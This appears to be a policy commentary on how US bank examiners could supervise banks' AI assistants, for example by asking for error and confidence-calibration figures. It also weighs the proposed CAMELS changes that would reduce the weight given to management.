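Bank examiners challenge banks from the outside, and they can demand documents and press for changes. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have the tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules.

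Examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations. According to Tolomia (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve treat these questions mainly as fact-finding and have not required specific practices. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

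Examiners could achieve a lot by asking how many of the assistant's released answers someone has checked, how many of those were wrong, and how many errors the stated confidence implied. Many banks may never have looked at these figures, but a bank with good records could supply them quickly. An opinion article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask about generative AI, "What is your effective challenge?" The three figures would answer that question more convincingly than a description of committees.

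Some evidence suggests that examiners' judgement adds information. Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* cites its author's research, in which examiners' assessments of management helped predict later falls in earnings and asset quality that balance-sheet measures often missed. This supports Harker's view that examination is a useful model to follow, but it doesn't show that examiners can judge a confidence estimate, which is a narrower and more technical task.

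The German results are harder for him to answer. Those supervisors had more power over banks' models than American examiners have over AI, because a bank couldn't use a model to calculate its capital requirements until they approved it. The banks' estimates were still too low. So the claim that examiners can "make sure" AI is safe is too strong, though they may well make it safer.

US bank supervision is also changing. Examiners rate banks under a six-component system called CAMELS, and one component is management. Starling Insights' *How US Bank Examination is Changing* (2026) describes a proposal to end management's special weight in the overall rating. Examiners would also generally need to show a link to the bank's financial condition before lowering the rating on management grounds. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the changes would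 make ratings reflect a bank's overall safety and soundness. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously held her post, called reducing the weight of management "misguided and shortsighted", according to Reg Report's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025).

Bowman's concern is reasonable, since an examiner could otherwise mark down a healthy bank over paperwork. But the change would weaken examination where it could help most with language models. If a bank has never checked its assistant's confidence, its accounts will look normal until the bad loans default, and by then it will be too late for the examiner to prevent the losses.
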